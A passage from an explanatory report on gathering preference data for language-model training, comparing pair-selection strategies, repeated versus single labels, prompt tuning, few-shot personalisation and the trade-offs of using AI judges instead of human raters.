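| A large model's response and a small model's, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

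Comparing two likely winners worked best in the 2024 experiment but did worse than random choice here. The 2024 software had to find the best of 100 responses, so close contests between strong candidates were useful, whereas DPO learns from the contrast between a good response and a bad one. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for a large difference between the responses produced a better chatbot than training on 60,000 random pairs.

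However, the best chatbot, shown in the last row of the table, was trained without any judgements, by assuming that the larger model's response was better. Much of the benefit seems to come from the contrast between the paired responses, so these chatbot scores are a poor measure of how well a method learns people's preferences. A single benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, also accounted for more than half of the advantage of best-against-worst pairs over random ones.

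### How different the two responses should be

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) reported an earlier experiment that reached the opposite conclusion about large differences. It recommends choosing pairs with small predicted differences and spending more of the budget in early rounds. In *Reviving The Classics* (2025), Shen, Sun and Ton recommend varied pairs with moderate differences.

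The Bradley-Terry model shows why moderate differences can be best for a reward model. Suppose we want to learn how much people value one feature, such as the number of useful examples in a response. If two responses differ by x in that feature and its true weight is 1, the information in one answer about the weight is

x² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance that the better response wins. The first factor is larger for responses that differ more, but P(1 − P) shrinks as the outcome becomes predictable.

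| Difference x | Chance that the better response wins | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |

For a reward model with a single feature, the most informative question is one that people answer the same way about 92% of the time. This result may not hold for DPO, but it may still explain some of the conflicting advice, since "large" in one experiment could be "moderate" in another.

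Experiments with simulated raters also don't measure the effort people need to answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that questions chosen only for how informative they are can be hard for people to answer. Liu and colleagues report that people took between 10 seconds and five minutes per pair for the large dataset described earlier. A method that needs a tenth as many comparisons saves no time if each one takes ten times as long.

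### Ask again or ask something new

A developer can also spend the budget on asking several raters the same question. Suppose each rater independently picks the better response 75% of the time. The 2024 simulated rater was about this reliable, since it gave the same answer twice only 62% of the time. With three raters, the majority is right 84.4% of the time (all three are right 42.2% of the time, and exactly two are right another 42.2%), at three times the cost of a single label.

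A label that is right 75% of the time carries 25% as much information as a perfect one, according to the (1 − 2r)² rule for random errors, where r is the error rate. The majority verdict from three such labels on the same pair carries 47%, while three single labels on different pairs carry 75% in total. Labeling new pairs is therefore about 1.6 times as informative for the same number of labels. Recording how many raters chose each response, instead of only the majority, raises the 47% to at most 52%.

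Labelling the same pair again becomes more attractive if a new pair is expensive to produce. With majority verdicts, the two options break even when producing a pair costs about 1.2 times as much as labelling it. Language models can write new responses cheaply, so *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating many candidates and paying to label only a chosen subset.

Experiments mostly favour asking new questions over collecting more labels for the same ones. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label training data for AI judges, which were trained on either 50,000 pairs with one label each or 5,000 pairs with ten. The judges trained on more pairs agreed with the majority label 3 to 4 percentage points more often than the best alternative, but only about one point more often on a separate set labelled by people. The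 two groups of judges also used different training methods, so the number of pairs may not explain the whole difference.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) gives a clearer comparison, though it uses data on emotions rather than preferences. It predicts how a panel of people would label items. Spreading a fixed number of labels over more items gave better predictions at all 15 labeling budgets tested, significantly so at 14. A second extra label on the same item improved predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that collecting single labels on more examples is also the best way to test which of two classifiers is more accurate.

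*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) finds that labelling more examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly only if the workers are reliable enough. Repeated labels are also necessary for measuring disagreement. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that reliable tests can need 20 to 100 raters per item when people's judgements differ and the analysis accounts for each rater's habits.

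The 84% figure also assumes that one response is better and that raters' errors are independent. If three people share a bias towards long answers, a majority vote will preserve it. Averaging can't help when raters have no settled preference, so a small part of the budget should still go to the repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.

### Tuning the prompt

Developers can also use comparisons to improve a language model's prompt without changing the model. Kayal and colleagues suggest treating this as preferential Bayesian optimisation. The settings are different versions of the prompt, and in each trial a person compares the responses from two versions. The round-based algorithm described earlier could discard weak prompts and concentrate on the rest. To share information between similar prompts, the surrogate would need a numerical measure of how alike they are.

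A single comparison is a noisy test of a prompt, because a prompt that helps with one task may hurt on another. If one prompt produces a better response than another on 60% of tasks, confirming this takes about 190 comparisons on different tasks, with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. If it is better on 55%, confirming this takes about 780. Prompt tuning can therefore plateau while small improvements remain, because there are too few comparisons to detect them. It can also plateau at the limit of the language model's ability, since no prompt can produce an answer the model is incapable of writing.

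Kayal and colleagues did not test their algorithm on prompts, so its efficiency for this purpose is unknown.

### Ten answers from one person

A single user will not answer thousands of questions, but their preferences may resemble a mixture of other people's. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses this resemblance to personalise a model's responses from the user's answers to 10 to 20 questions. Predictors trained on data from earlier wearers similarly helped to tune exoskeletons.

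Researchers first collect comparisons from many people, recording who made each one, and train a network to produce several base scores for any response. A user's reward for a response is a weighted sum of these scores. Suppose one base score measures brevity and another measures warmth, and a user's weights are 2 and −1. A response with scores of 1 and 0.5 has a reward of 1.5 for this user, and one with scores of 0.2 and 1 has a reward of −0.6. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the user will choose the first 89% of the time. The network learns the real base scores from the data, and they may not have such simple meanings.

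For a new user, the software only has to estimate the weights. After each answer, it finds the combination of weights whose estimate is most uncertain and generates two responses that differ in that respect. If the user has already shown a clear preference for short responses, the next pair might be equally short but differ in warmth.

With simulated users, personalising from five answers was enough to beat a standard reward model that ignored individual differences. With real users, the personalised responses won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default responses. Most users might have liked the same changes, though, so the win rate does not measure how much of the benefit came from personalisation. Showing each person responses tuned for someone else would help separate personal benefits from general ones, as the generic settings did in the exoskeleton experiments.

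These methods need fewer questions because they restrict what the model can represent. *LoRe* (2025) also fits only a few weights for each new user, which can't be negative and must add up to one. It therefore can't represent someone who dislikes what a base score rewards unless another base score rewards the opposite. Collecting more answers from that person would not remove the error.

Training data from a wider range of people might help avoid a plateau. In the error bound from *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), some error remains when the number of raters is fixed, even if each rater gives unlimited answers. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different randomly chosen person. In practice, developers still need more than one answer from some people to learn which preferences go together. *Cold-Start Personalization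 via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses such correlations to choose questions. If people who want short responses usually want plain language too, a question about one preference also gives information about the other.

### Labels from AI models

AI judges can supply far more labels than people can for the same money. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) puts the cost of a GPT-4o preference label at $0.0011 and cites $0.67 for a human one. At those prices, $10,000 buys about 15,000 human labels or 9 million AI labels.

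More labels do not always make up for lower quality. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels costing $1 with weak ones costing $0.10, on five tasks with known answers. With budgets up to $64, buying only weak labels worked best. Between $256 and $1,024 a mixture worked best, and above that, buying only good labels did. The thresholds will differ for other tasks and prices, but the results show that cheap labels can be the right choice at first and then limit performance as spending grows.

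People can focus on labelling the pairs that AI judges are most likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI model to label every pair, trains a reward model on those labels, and ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Strong agreement usually indicates an easy pair with a correct label. If the reward model strongly contradicts a label, the method reverses it automatically. People label the next most doubtful pairs, and the cycle repeats with a new reward model. On two public datasets, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% as many human labels.

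The method finds inconsistent errors more easily than consistent ones. If the AI judge always favours confident answers, the reward model will learn to favour them too, and the wrong labels will look reliable. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the apparently easy pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. This check can reveal a serious mismatch with human judgement, but may miss a bias that affects only a few kinds of prompt.

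Software can replace the judge on tasks with checkable answers. Performance on these tasks also kept improving longest in the ByteDance experiments. But a program that passes every test may still be hard to read, or may do something its user did not want. People have to decide what the tests should cover, and many requests have no correct answer to check against.

AI judges also apply standards learned from people. The simulated raters in the efficient-exploration experiments learned from human feedback, so their labels extend earlier human judgements to new responses. Those judgements can become outdated, as they did at Meta, so developers still need new human comparisons even if AI models supply most of the training labels.

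People may find these comparisons harder as responses become more complex. Asghari and colleagues suggest that an AI model could explain why one response is better and a person could check the explanation. They also suggest debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges the arguments. Both are proposals for future work. An explanation that saves the rater time could also steer their choice.
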